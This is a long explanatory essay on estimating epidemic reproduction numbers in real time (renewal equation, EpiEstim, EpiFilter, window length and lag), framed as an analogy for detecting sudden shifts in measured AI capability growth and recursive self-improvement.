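# Epidemic reproduction-number forecasting under changing behaviour, and what it implies for detecting sudden shifts in AI capability growth

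## What is being compared when AI growth is set beside an epidemic?

Epidemiologists forecast an epidemic by estimating how fast the infection is spreading and projecting future case numbers. Their best-known measure is the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. It is difficult to estimate in real time because case reports arrive late and miss many infections, and because people change their habits once the disease worries them.

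Analysts of artificial intelligence face a similar problem. They track the measured abilities of AI models from year to year and ask whether the pace of improvement has changed. Meanwhile, AI companies and governments act on the same trend, and AI models do a growing part of the research that produces their successors. Epidemiologists have worked on their version of the problem for much longer, which raises the question of how much of their method would transfer to AI.

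### How epidemiologists measure spread

The basic count is incidence, the number of new infections in a period, usually a day or a week. Epidemiologists rarely observe infections directly, so they infer them from positive tests, hospital admissions and deaths.

Epidemiologists use incidence to estimate the reproduction number at time t, written R_t, which is the average number of people one infected person would infect under the conditions at that time. According to *Rt*, an explainer from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, those conditions include how many people remain susceptible, how they behave, which public health measures apply and how transmissible the current variant is. The epidemic grows when R_t is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. R_t does not measure the epidemic's size, so hospitals can be full even when R_t is 0.9.

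The basic reproduction number, R0, is the reproduction number at the start of an outbreak, when nobody is immune or has changed their behaviour. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) reports early estimates for the COVID-19 virus ranging from 2.0 to 6.5 in different countries. It also notes that R0 depends on both the virus and how people in a given place mix.

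The reproduction number, R, measures growth per generation of infections, so converting it to growth over time requires the generation interval, which is the time between one person's infection and the infection of someone they infect. Suppose 100 people catch a disease on the same day, the generation interval is exactly five days, and R is 2. They infect 200 people on day 5, those infect 400 on day 10, and by day 20 there are 1,600 new infections per generation. If R is 0.8, the same 100 people infect 80, those infect 64, and there are only about 41 new infections on day 20. The outbreak then dies out after roughly 500 infections, including the first 100.

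Incidence doubles every five days in the first case and halves about every fifteen and a half days in the second. If the generation interval were lengthened to ten days, the R = 2 outbreak would take ten days to double, even though R had not changed.

The exponential growth rate, r, describes the same growth or decline as a proportional change per day. It is about 0.14 per day in the first example and about −0.045 in the second. An epidemic grows when r is above zero and shrinks when r is below it. Pellis, Birrell and colleagues, in *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*, often prefer r to R because analysts can estimate r directly from the data, while R requires an extra assumption about the timing of transmission.

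The doubling time depends on that assumption. In the simplest compartmental model, which moves people between susceptible, infected and recovered groups, R0 is the transmission rate divided by the recovery rate, and r is the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. With R0 still at 2 and an average generation interval of five days, this model gives a doubling time of about three and a half days, compared with five in the example above. The doubling time is shorter because some people in the model infect others well before day 5, and those early infections start multiplying sooner.

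### Steady rules and broken ones

A random process is stationary when its statistical properties do not change over time. Case counts in a growing outbreak are not stationary, because their average keeps rising, but the rule that generates them can stay the same. If each infected person infects two others on average this week and again next week, transmission is stationary in this looser sense, and forecasting is mostly arithmetic.

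The rule fails when behaviour or policy changes. The first COVID-19 lockdown in the United Kingdom, in March 2020, turned growth into decline. Pellis and colleagues attribute this to changed contact patterns, not to a shortage of people to infect. One model that informed the British response estimated that R_t fell from 2.5 to less than 0.5. Over four generations, 100 infections become about 3,900 at R = 2.5 and about six at R = 0.5, so a forecaster who assumed R would stay at 2.5 would have been wrong by a factor of several hundred.

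Immunity also lowers transmission, but usually as a gradual drift. A lockdown is closer to a regime change, meaning a lasting change in the process that generates the data. A week of odd numbers after a public holiday is a fluctuation, although at the time it can look like a regime change.

### Three quantities called AI growth

Frontier capability is the measured ability of the best AI model that exists at a given date, released or not. Outsiders seldom see it, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one exception, in which METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study of catastrophic risks.

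Deployed capability is the measured ability of the models that people outside the developer can use, and public trend lines mostly track it. It can stay flat while a company keeps a stronger model to itself, then jump when that model is released, even without a new technical advance at that time. A break in the deployed trend is therefore weak evidence of when a break occurred at the frontier.

Adoption is the number or share of people, firms or agents that use an AI system or a particular capability. It depends on more than what AI can do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that companies might still employ people even if AI could do research equally well at the same cost, because of regulation or slow diffusion. Adoption resembles an infection more closely than the other two quantities do, at least on the surface, because it is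 a head count with a true zero and one user may well bring in the next.

Two measures dominate discussion of the other two quantities. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gives each model a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests with graded answers. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which reflects frontier capability more closely because it also uses internal benchmarks and unreleased models.

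A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models and uses mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs; AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from skilled contractors new to the problem, and someone who already knew the code would often need less.

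### The problem both fields share

Epidemiologists and AI analysts both have to tell a lasting change from noise. For epidemics, Vegvari and colleagues explain that a short estimation window gives noisy values of R_t, while a long one can miss a sudden change. The problem is harder for AI analysts in one respect, because important models appear a few at a time rather than every day. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares a constant rate of progress with a single break in the trend and with several smoothly accelerating curves, which imply quite different futures.

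The uncertainty is large even where evaluators have unusual access. METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Across that interval, a year of progress at the earlier rate would take between about four and nine months.

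Data on both epidemics and AI also arrive late. For COVID-19 models, Pellis and colleagues give average delays of about ten days from infection to hospital admission and about three weeks from infection to death. The CDC responds with nowcasting, which estimates the final count for recent days from the partial count so far and the delays measured in recent data. In AI, METR needs at least one or two weeks to run a time-horizon evaluation and skips some models entirely. The wait between a model's first internal use and its release is probably longer. Companies set that wait separately for each model, so past delays predict the next one less well than they do in hospital reporting.

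Some evidence about AI is never made public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

People also act on estimates of the trend, and their actions can change it. In June 2020 one British model estimated R_t for North West England at 1.01, with a 51% probability that it was above 1. Pellis and colleagues recount that this figure was used to justify keeping schools closed in Greater Manchester, against the national policy of reopening. An estimate that gave nearly even odds of R_t being above or below 1 thus influenced the contacts that would determine the next estimate. Epidemiologists call for caution here, but the episode also shows why a forecast that turns out wrong may have been reasonable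 when it was made.

AI growth may have the same feedback loop. Anthropic said it redacted details that could speed up other developers. If it was right about their effect, publishing a complete account of the pace of AI research would change that pace. Developers can also tune their models to particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges, which raises the measured score without an equal rise in general ability. This is roughly like a change in testing practice during an epidemic, which alters the reported numbers without affecting transmission.

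### Counted infections and constructed scores

The most visible difference is that infections are events that can be counted, whereas a capability score is an estimate of a model's position on a scale that researchers built. Health agencies may miss most infections, but a true number exists, and each infection came from an earlier one.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They assume that each model has one capability number and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, then fit the S-shaped curves that best relate these to the scores of around 200 models on around 40 benchmarks. They acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies what a model can do, but they use one so that they can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

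Dividing one ECI score by another can't give a reproduction number for AI, because the ratio depends on where the scale's zero is set. On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, a ratio of 1.15. Epoch AI could subtract 100 from every score without changing any finding, but the scores would then be 30 and 50, a ratio of 1.67. The subtraction would not change the differences between scores, so rates of progress can still be compared. If scores rise twice as many points a year as before, progress on that scale has doubled in speed.

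The time horizon avoids this problem because hours have a true zero, so a doubling is meaningful. Its weakness is the supply of tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. By November it was evaluating public models again, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the second half of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

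Bad measurement is less of a problem for epidemic counts than for AI capability scores. If hospitals consistently detect one infection in ten, the undercount cancels out when epidemiologists estimate R_t by dividing new infections by the earlier infections that caused them. Under-detection distorts R_t only when the detected fraction changes quickly. A constant offset in ECI scores also cancels out when analysts subtract one score from another, but new benchmark results can change the scores of old models because Epoch AI fits all the data together. Late reports change past case counts too, but those counts eventually settle on a final tally. Epidemiology's advantage is smaller for R_t itself, which nobody observes directly, so the CDC has to check its estimates against simulated epidemics.

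A separate difficulty is that the two kinds of growth have different causes. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (Steyn, Parag and colleagues, 2025) uses the renewal equation to relate today's cases to a weighted sum of past ones. This works because new cases come from past ones. New AI capability comes from computing power, data and human researchers as well as from earlier models, so even a perfect capability score would not show how much of this year's gain came from last year's models.

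### The nearest existing models

Nobody appears to have published a renewal model of AI capability growth, fitted to capability scores in the way epidemiologists fit one to case counts. The closest work is that of Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, who derives a "recursive reproduction number" for AI research:

R_AI = χa/σ

Here a is the boost that a gain in capability could give to later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing and deployment to reach the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. A small extra gain in capability grows over successive development cycles if the reproduction number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

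R_AI only partly resembles R_t. An epidemic shrinks when R_t is below 1, but capability in Burtsev's model keeps rising when R_AI is below 1 because ordinary research continues. Fast growth can also come from more money and computing power alone. Burtsev therefore warns that the slope of a benchmark trend is not enough to tell whether R_AI is above or below 1. In an epidemic, rising case counts do show that R_t is above 1, once they are corrected for delays and changes in testing. Burtsev also chose illustrative values for the strength of the feedback and for how much harder research gets, since existing data do not identify them.

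Cunningham and colleagues derive a related threshold from an economic model. In the model, progress accelerates without extra outside inputs if a 1% improvement in algorithms leads, through all the feedback loops, to more than a 1% increase in the rate of further improvement. By their tentative calibration, this requires each additional ECI point to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual increase per point has been around 9% since coding agents arrived, and think it has been growing lately.

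Most other models have no generation interval. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the common approach, in which a differential equation ties the rate of improvement to the current level of capability. A renewal equation also needs the history, with a weight for each past date. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) applies a compartmental model to AI, but it models the spread of bad data, as AI-generated material contaminates training data, rather than the spread of ability.

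There is no finished model that compares AI growth to an epidemic. Anyone who wants the comparison has to build it from the epidemic side, starting with how a reproduction number is estimated from case counts, and test each part against what is known about AI.

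## How is a reproduction number computed from case counts?

Epidemiologists compute R_t by dividing today's new infections by a measure of how infectious previously infected people are today. That measure is the hardest part to work out, because someone infected yesterday may not be able to pass the disease on yet, and someone infected two months ago has usually recovered.

### The renewal equation

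Suppose that one person who caught the disease s days ago infects k(t, s) others, on average, on day t. If I_(t−s) people caught it on that earlier day, together they cause k(t, s) × I_(t−s) of today's infections. Adding up over all earlier days gives the expected number of new infections, E[I_t]:

E[I_t] = Σ k(t, s) I_(t−s)

So far this is bookkeeping. Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski (2026), in *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers*, define R_t as the sum of k(t, s) over all s, as if today's conditions lasted for a whole infection. They then divide each k(t, s) by R_t to get w_s, the share of a person's onward infections that happen s days after their own. The shares add up to 1 and form the distribution of the generation interval. If they stay the same from day to day, then k(t, s) = R_t × w_s, and R_t comes out of the sum:

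E[I_t] = R_t × Σ w_s I_(t−s)

This is the renewal equation. The weighted sum on the right, which epidemiologists often write as Λ_t, measures how infectious the infected population is today.

The main concern is the assumption that the shares are constant. Fraser (2007) explains in *Estimating Individual and Household Reproduction Numbers in an Emerging Epidemic* that infectiousness must follow the same pattern over the course of an infection, though its overall level can change. A lockdown that halves everyone's contacts meets this condition, but isolating people once they fall ill does not, because it removes late transmission but not early transmission.

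For an example, suppose that 20% of onward infections happen after one day, 50% after two days and 30% after three. The last three days brought 100, 120 and 150 infections, latest last. Then

Λ_t = 0.2 × 150 + 0.5 × 120 + 0.3 × 100 = 120

If 180 people catch the disease today and today's weighted sum is 120, R_t is 180/120 = 1.5. Dividing by yesterday's 150 cases alone would give 1.2, which is a daily growth factor, not a reproduction number. The same equation can forecast tomorrow's cases. If R_t stays at 1.5, tomorrow's weighted sum is 147 and the expected count is about 220.

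Leaving infections out of the weighted sum can badly distort the estimated reproduction number. The Epiverse-TRACE tutorial *Introduction to the Renewal equation* uses an example with five cases on day 1, seven on day 2, and 15% of transmission occurring one day after infection. The estimate for day 2 is 7/(5 × 0.15), or 9.33, and it falls to 0.95 by day 4. In a real outbreak, most of those seven people would probably have caught the disease from someone infected before the records began.

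Imported cases also push the estimate up. If 30 of the 180 people in the example caught the disease abroad, local transmission accounts for only 150 infections and R_t is 1.25. Mishra, Berah and colleagues (2020), in *On the derivation of the renewal equation from an age-dependent branching process*, add a separate term for imports. They derive the renewal equation as the average of a random process in which each infected person infects a random number of others after a random delay. Pakkanen, Miscouridou and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying incidence and prevalence under a time-varying general branching process*, warn that when R_t changes, the usual equation works for new infections but not for the number of people currently infected.

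### Putting an error bar on the ratio

A ratio of 1.5 could come from 180 infections or from 18, and the smaller count is much weaker evidence. Cori, Ferguson and colleagues built EpiEstim, a tool that accounts for this, and described it in *A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics* (2013). They treat each day's count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean R_t × Λ_t. They also assume that R_t is constant over a window of days, a week in most of their examples.

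Their method is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a probability distribution for R before anyone looks at the counts. They use a gamma distribution with shape a and scale b, whose mean is ab. Poisson counts and a gamma prior combine into an updated distribution, the posterior, which is also a gamma:

shape = a + ΣI_s

scale = 1 / (1/b + ΣΛ_s)

The posterior mean is the shape times the scale, (a + ΣI_s) / (1/b + ΣΛ_s), where both sums run over the days of the window. When there are many cases, it is close to the ratio of infections to total infectiousness, ΣI_s / ΣΛ_s.

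Cori and colleagues set a = 1 and b = 5, which gives a prior mean of 5. With a one-day window and the numbers above, the posterior mean is 181/120.2, or about 1.51, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.29 to 1.73. If every count were a tenth as large, the mean would be about 1.56 and the interval would run from about 0.94 to 2.33, so the analyst could no longer rule out that the epidemic was shrinking. Constant under-reporting widens the interval in the same way.

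According to the web appendix to *A New Framework and Software*, the posterior's standard deviation divided by its mean is 1/√(a + ΣI_s). Apart from a small contribution from the prior, precision depends on the number of cases in the window. Reducing the ratio to 0.3 takes 11 cases, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 99.

The interval covers only some of the uncertainty. For the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, Cori and colleagues estimated a peak R of 12.2, with a 95% interval from 10.0 to 14.7, at the time of a known superspreading event, in which very few people infect many others. The Poisson model treats those infections as independent, although they depended heavily on one source. The interval is therefore too narrow for predicting how many people the next hundred cases would have infected.

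Infections aren't observed directly, so EpiEstim usually works with dates of symptom onset. It replaces the generation interval with the serial interval, the time from one person's symptoms to the symptoms of someone they infect. Cori and colleagues show that the two intervals have the same distribution if people become infectious only when symptoms start or later, and if their infectiousness after symptoms start doesn't depend on the incubation period. COVID-19 doesn't meet the first condition, because people can infect others before they feel ill. Other methods, including that of Goldwasser and colleagues, first use reporting delays to reconstruct the dates of infection and then estimate R_t.

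### Today's conditions or one cohort's fate

There are two reasonable ways to count who infects whom. In the example, people infected yesterday account for 30 of the 120 units of infectiousness, so on average they caused a quarter of today's 180 infections, or 45. The 120 people infected two days ago caused 90, and the 100 infected three days ago caused 45. The three groups therefore caused 0.3, 0.75 and 0.45 of today's infections per person, respectively.

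Those three figures add up to 1.5, the instantaneous reproduction number, which combines one day's transmission from people at different stages of infection. R_t refers to this number unless stated otherwise. The cohort reproduction number is instead the average number of infections caused by people in a single group. Yesterday's 150 people have caused an average of 0.3 infections each so far, and an analyst needs two more days of counts to complete that group's total.

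Cori and colleagues compare the difference to that between life expectancy and actual lifespan. Life expectancy in 2013 can be calculated immediately from that year's death rates, but the average lifespan of people born in 2013 takes about a century to observe.

Wallinga and Teunis (2004), in *Different Epidemic Curves for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Reveal Similar Impacts*, devised the standard estimator of the cohort number. In principle they would weigh every possible tree of who infected whom, but an outbreak of only 50 cases has almost 7 × 10^82 of them. They work with pairs of cases instead. If case i fell ill at time t_i and case j at time t_j, the probability that j infected i is

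p_ij = w(t_i − t_j) / Σ_k w(t_i − t_k)

where the sum runs over everyone who might have infected i. Adding p_ij over all i gives the expected number of people whom j infected.

They applied this to SARS in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada, whose epidemic curves looked quite different. People whose symptoms began before the first global alert on 12 March 2003 caused about three further cases each. Those who fell ill later caused about 0.7 each, except in Canada, where the figure was about 1.0. Chance, especially superspreading, could have produced most of the visible difference between the curves, so a higher number of cases was not by itself evidence that a place had controlled the disease less well.

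The cohort number makes it hard to date a change because it starts to fall before the change happens. Suppose R_t drops overnight from 1.5 to 0.5, with the same weights as before. People infected four days before the drop transmit only under the old conditions, so their cohort number is 1.5. For people infected three, two and one days before the drop, it is 1.2, 0.7 and 0.5, because they are still infectious when conditions change. The cohort estimate also falls artificially towards zero at the end of the data, since the latest cases have not had time to infect anyone, so the instantaneous number is better for real-time work.

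### From the growth rate to R

Sometimes the only reliable figure is the growth rate, r. In an epidemic growing steadily at rate r, the number of people infected a days ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−ra). Putting that into the renewal equation and cancelling today's infections from both sides leaves

1/R = ∫ e^(−ra) g(a) da

where g(a) is the generation interval distribution, now in continuous time. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, used this equation to explain why biologists had been using several incompatible formulas for R. Each formula follows from a different assumed shape for g(a). If intervals are exponentially distributed with mean T, then R = 1 + rT. If every interval is exactly T, then R = e^(rT).

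If cases double every five days, r is about 0.139 per day. The table compares R for a five-day mean interval with Wallinga and Lipsitch's results for the 1918 influenza pandemic in American cities. In their analysis, r was 0.20 per day, and the mean interval of 2.85 days came from a Japanese household study.

| Assumed generation intervals | Five-day doubling time, five-day mean | 1918 influenza |
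|---|---|---|
| Exponentially distributed | 1.69 | 1.57 |
| Two equal exponential stages in sequence | 1.81 | 1.65 |
| Histogram observed in households | – | 1.73 |
| All exactly equal to the mean | 2.00 | 1.77 |

Fixed intervals give the highest R for a given growth rate and mean interval. When intervals vary, some infections happen early and start spreading sooner, so a smaller R produces the same growth. For influenza, the assumed shape of the interval distribution changes R by about 13%. The shape matters far more when the epidemic grows a lot within one generation. For hepatitis C, with growth of about 10% a year and a mean interval of around 20 years, Wallinga and Lipsitch get an R of 2.9 from exponential intervals and 6.8 from fixed ones.

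### When a compartmental model is a renewal equation

SIR, the simplest compartmental model, takes its name from its susceptible, infectious and recovered groups. In a population of N people, let S(t) be the number susceptible and Y(t) the number infectious. Each infectious person makes β(t) potentially infecting contacts a day, of which a fraction S(t)/N reach someone susceptible, and infectious people recover at rate γ. The model is then

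new infections per day = β(t) × S(t)/N × Y(t)

dS/dt = −β(t) S(t) Y(t)/N

dY/dt = β(t) S(t) Y(t)/N − γY(t)

An infection lasts 1/γ days on average, so the reproduction number is

R_t = β(t)S(t) / (γN)

This looks unlike the renewal equation, but the two are the same model under the right conditions. A fraction e^(−γa) of the people infected a days ago are still infectious, so Y(t) is the sum of all past infections, each multiplied by e^(−γa). Substituting this for Y(t), and then multiplying and dividing by γ, gives

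new infections per day = R_t × ∫ γe^(−γa) i(t − a) da

where i(t − a) is the rate of new infections a days ago. That is a renewal equation whose weights follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/γ.

*On the Equivalence of Instantaneous and Mechanistic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) extends the result to the SEIR model, which adds an exposed group who are infected but not yet infectious. The weight for day k is the probability of being infectious k days after exposure, divided by the mean length of the infectious period. For example, if everyone is infectious only on the second and third days, the weights for the first three days are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The match requires homogeneous mixing (any two people are equally likely to meet). The length of each stage must also stay the same over time, or the weights would change.

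Fitting the renewal equation to case counts gives a value of R_t but not the reason for it. If the transmission rate β is 0.4 and the recovery rate γ is 0.2, R0 is 2. R_t then falls to 1.5 if a quarter of the population becomes immune, or if nobody is immune but people cut their contacts by a quarter. Case counts up to that day may not distinguish these two causes, but the forecasts differ, because contacts can return to normal in a week and immunity usually lasts longer.

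Pellis and colleagues separate the two causes with a control reproduction number, β(t)/γ, which excludes immunity. In their example, R0 is 4 and restrictions lower the control number to 2, so the epidemic declines once more than half the population is immune. If the government lifts the restrictions at that point, the epidemic grows again and can keep growing until 75% are immune.

Depletion of susceptible people also ends an SIR epidemic without any change in behaviour. With R0 = 2 and constant contacts, infections start to fall once half the population is no longer susceptible. In a renewal model with R fixed at 1.5, infections rise forever. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* (Bouros, Gavaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a lack of self-regulation. Ignoring depletion seldom matters over a few days. If 0.03% of a fully susceptible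 population catches the disease each day, ten days of infections lower R_t by only 0.3%. At 1% a day they lower it by 10%, and the forecast would benefit from including S(t), which is possible in a renewal model too. The modeller can also let β(t) respond to the epidemic, but this requires a theory of how people behave.

A less visible weakness of compartmental models is that their structure determines the shape of the generation interval. An SIR model assumes exponentially distributed intervals, but real intervals often have another shape. Adding more stages makes the intervals less variable and usually more realistic. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* (2020) criticises a popular estimator by Bettencourt and Ribeiro for assuming exponential intervals, and recommends the method of Cori and colleagues instead.

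### When the generation interval is wrong

Suppose an outbreak doubles every five days until a lockdown, then halves every five days. If every generation interval is five days, R falls from 2 to 0.5, a cut of 75%. An analyst who wrongly assumes eight days gets 3.03 and 0.33, a cut of 89%. Assuming too long an interval moves both estimates further from 1 and so overstates the effect of the lockdown. During steady growth or decline, this error cannot put the estimate on the wrong side of 1, because every generation interval distribution gives R = 1 when the growth rate r is 0.

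A change in the interval is harder to deal with. If a new variant shortens it from eight days to five while each person still infects two others, the doubling time also falls from eight days to five. An analyst still using the eight-day interval would mistake this faster growth for a rise in R from 2 to 3.03.

Behaviour can also change the interval. In the first example, each person caused 0.3, 0.75 and 0.45 infections on the first, second and third days. If patients now isolate before the third day, R_t falls to 1.05 and the expected count for today is 135. Dividing 135 by the old weighted sum of 120 gives an estimate of about 1.13. The error is only 7%, but when R_t is just below 1, an error of that size can make a shrinking epidemic look like a growing one. Wallinga and Teunis tested their estimator on simulated SARS outbreaks and found that its average error stayed below 5% in the basic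 case, and below 15% with incomplete reporting and changing intervals. These results are reassuring for SARS, but the simulations covered only that kind of disease.

The interval is difficult to measure even when it stays constant. Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, distinguish the intrinsic distribution, which belongs in the equation, from the distributions contact tracers observe looking forward from an infector or backward from the person infected. If tracers asked today's 180 people in the first example when their infectors caught the disease, they would find intervals of one, two and three days for about 25%, 50% and 25% of them. The true weights are 20%, 50% and 30%. Recent infectors are over-represented because the epidemic is growing, so there are more of them.

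The mean observed interval shortens further when several infectious people could each infect the same susceptible person. *Generation interval contraction and epidemic data analysis* (2007) describes this as a race in which only the first infectious contact causes infection.

One way to handle uncertainty about the serial interval is to repeat the estimate over many plausible intervals, as Cori and colleagues did for the 1918 epidemic in Baltimore. The median R changed by 3% or less, although the credible intervals widened. *A new method for the joint estimation of instantaneous reproductive number* (2023) instead estimates R_t and the serial interval together from daily counts alone, with good results on simulated data and plausible ones on seven historical epidemics. If cases grow at a steady exponential rate, however, joint estimation needs outside evidence about the interval, because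 a high R with long intervals fits the counts as well as a lower R with short ones.

### Populations that do not mix evenly

People differ widely in how many others they infect. Fraser shows that these differences average out of the expected counts if everyone mixes at random, so the ordinary renewal equation still holds. They do not average out when infectious people tend to infect others like themselves.

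Suppose a population has two groups. Each infected person in group A infects 1.5 others in A and 0.5 in B, and each in group B infects 0.5 in A and 0.5 in B. An outbreak starts with 100 people in B, who infect 50 in each group, so the ratio between the first two generations is 1. The following generations number 150, 250 and 425, with ratios of 1.5, 1.67 and 1.70. The ratio settles at about 1.71, which is the largest eigenvalue of the table of who infects whom and the proper reproduction number for the whole population. An analyst with only the total counts would see R rise by more than two thirds, although neither the virus nor anyone's behaviour had changed. Counts broken down by group would show that group A's share of infections had grown.

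Bouros and colleagues derive the corresponding R_t for groups that also differ in their generation intervals. This R_t depends only on contacts and infection risks, not on the intervals. The intervals still affect the growth rate, and changing the interval of the group with the most contacts affects it most.

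## How quickly can the estimate follow a sudden change in transmission?

A lockdown can lower R_t overnight, but estimates usually take days or weeks to show it. Part of the delay arises because most methods pool several days of counts to reduce noise, so for a while they mix days from before and after the change. The rest arises because an infection enters the counts only after the person falls ill, takes a test, and a laboratory reports the result.

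### Delay against noise in a sliding window

EpiEstim produces one value of R for a window of recent days. Suppose R_t drops overnight from 1.5 to 0.8 while Λ_t, the weighted sum of past infections, stays constant. A seven-day estimate is then the average of the seven daily values. Three days after the drop, it averages four days at 1.5 and three at 0.8, which gives 1.2. After five days the estimate is 1.0, and it falls below 1 only on the sixth day.

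For a window of n days, the estimate reaches 1 after k days, where

k = n × (R_before − 1) / (R_before − R_after)

The delay therefore depends on R_t before and after the change, as well as on the length of the window. If R_t fell from 1.1 to 0.5, the estimate from the same seven-day window would drop below 1 on the second day.

A one-day window removes this delay but is much noisier. Suppose Λ_t is 20, so that about 30 people catch the disease each day before the drop and 16 after it. While R_t is 1.5, the one-day estimate has a standard deviation of 0.27 and would fall below 1 by chance about once every six or seven weeks. After the drop, it would still be 1 or higher on nearly one day in five. A seven-day estimate would almost never fall below 1 by chance before the drop. If Λ_t were 2,000, the one-day standard deviation would be below 0.03, and there would be much less reason to average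 over several days.

In *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, Gostic and colleagues simulated an epidemic whose R0 moved abruptly from 2.0 to 0.8 and later to 1.15. The Cori estimator followed both changes when it used a one-day window and every infection was observed on the day it happened. The renewal equation itself can therefore respond quickly, but real data rarely allow such a short window. Pellis and colleagues report that British groups used windows of 5 to 28 days during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the example above, an estimate with a 28-day window would take three weeks to fall below 1.

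Parag and Donnelly proposed choosing the window length that best predicts the next counts. Xu, He and Zhang (2025), in *Improved estimation of the effective reproduction number with heterogeneous transmission rates*, object that a fixed length can still miss the points where R_t changes. A length that works best while transmission is steady is probably too long for the week of a lockdown, when transmission changes quickly.

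### Methods that let R_t drift

Instead of holding R_t constant within a window, an analyst can let it change a little every day. EpiFilter, which Parag developed, does this with a random walk:

R_t = R_(t−1) + η √R_(t−1) × ε

Here ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and η sets the size of a typical daily step. Xu and colleagues use η = 0.1.

EpiFilter works recursively, updating yesterday's estimate with today's count. It starts with a list of possible values of R_t, such as a thousand values between 0.01 and 5, and a probability for each. The prediction step spreads each probability over neighbouring values, because R_t may have moved since yesterday. The update step multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing today's count if that value were true, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

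At R_t = 1.5 the standard deviation of a daily step is 0.12, so an overnight drop of 0.7 is a very unlikely event under the model. How quickly the estimate gets there depends on the number of cases. In a normal approximation, the filter closes a fixed share of the gap between its prediction and the day's observed ratio:

share = p / (1 + p), where p = (x + √(x² + 4x)) / 2 and x = η²Λ_t

The filter acts like a window that gets shorter when cases are plentiful. With η = 0.1, the estimate closes 95% of the remaining gap to the new reproduction number each day when Λ_t is 2,000, 36% when it is 20 and 13% when it is 2. After a drop from 1.5 to 0.8, the estimate would on average fall below 1 on the first, third and ninth day respectively. With Λ_t at 20, the filter's estimate gets there in half the time a seven-day window takes, but with about a quarter more random scatter.

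Filtering estimates the reproduction number on day t using only the counts up to that day. Smoothing revises that estimate using later counts. Smoothing usually dates a break more accurately, but the later counts aren't available on day t, so the accuracy of a smoothed curve is weak evidence of how soon an analyst would have noticed the change.

Temfack and Wyse (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models*, use a different kind of random walk. They divide the Irish population into four age groups and give each group a multiplier β_t for its risk of infection per contact:

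log β_t = 2 log β_(t−1) − log β_(t−2) + noise

Under this second-order random walk, the recent trend continues unless noise changes it. One large downward shock therefore makes β_t keep falling, and an overnight drop to a new steady level needs a second shock of equal size in the opposite direction the next day. If β_t fell by the same proportion as a drop from 1.5 to 0.8, each shock would be 0.63 on the log scale. The model initially assumes typical daily noise of about 0.02. The data can raise this, but the model clearly suits gradual changes better than abrupt ones such as lockdowns.

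Temfack and Wyse fit the model by sequential Monte Carlo, or particle filtering. The method keeps hundreds of simulated epidemics, called particles, each with its own history of infections and transmission. When a day's reports arrive, it randomly extends each particle by one day and weights it by how well it matches the reports. It then copies the particles that match well and discards most of the others. This works even when there are too many unknowns for a grid like EpiFilter's. After an abrupt change, however, there may be no particle whose transmission has changed enough, and the estimate can then take several rounds to catch up.

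A particle can also fit one age group well and another badly, so Temfack and Wyse resample the groups separately. They keep 31 days of each particle's history so they can use today's reports to correct estimates for people infected weeks ago.

EpiNow2, which the CDC uses for influenza, replaces the random walk with a Gaussian process on log R_t. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in which values on neighbouring days are strongly correlated and the correlation weakens as the days get further apart. This gives a sudden drop a very low prior probability, so when R_t does drop suddenly, the fitted curve tends to start falling too early and finish too late.

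### Methods that let R_t jump

Penalised fitting chooses the curve with the lowest total of misfit and roughness, so its response to a sudden change depends heavily on how it measures roughness. Suppose the penalty is the sum of squared daily changes. A drop of 0.7 in one day adds 0.49 to the total, while seven daily drops of 0.1 add only 0.07, so the fitted curve will be gradual unless a sudden drop fits the counts much better. If the penalty uses absolute changes instead, both curves add 0.7, and the choice depends only on which fits the counts better.

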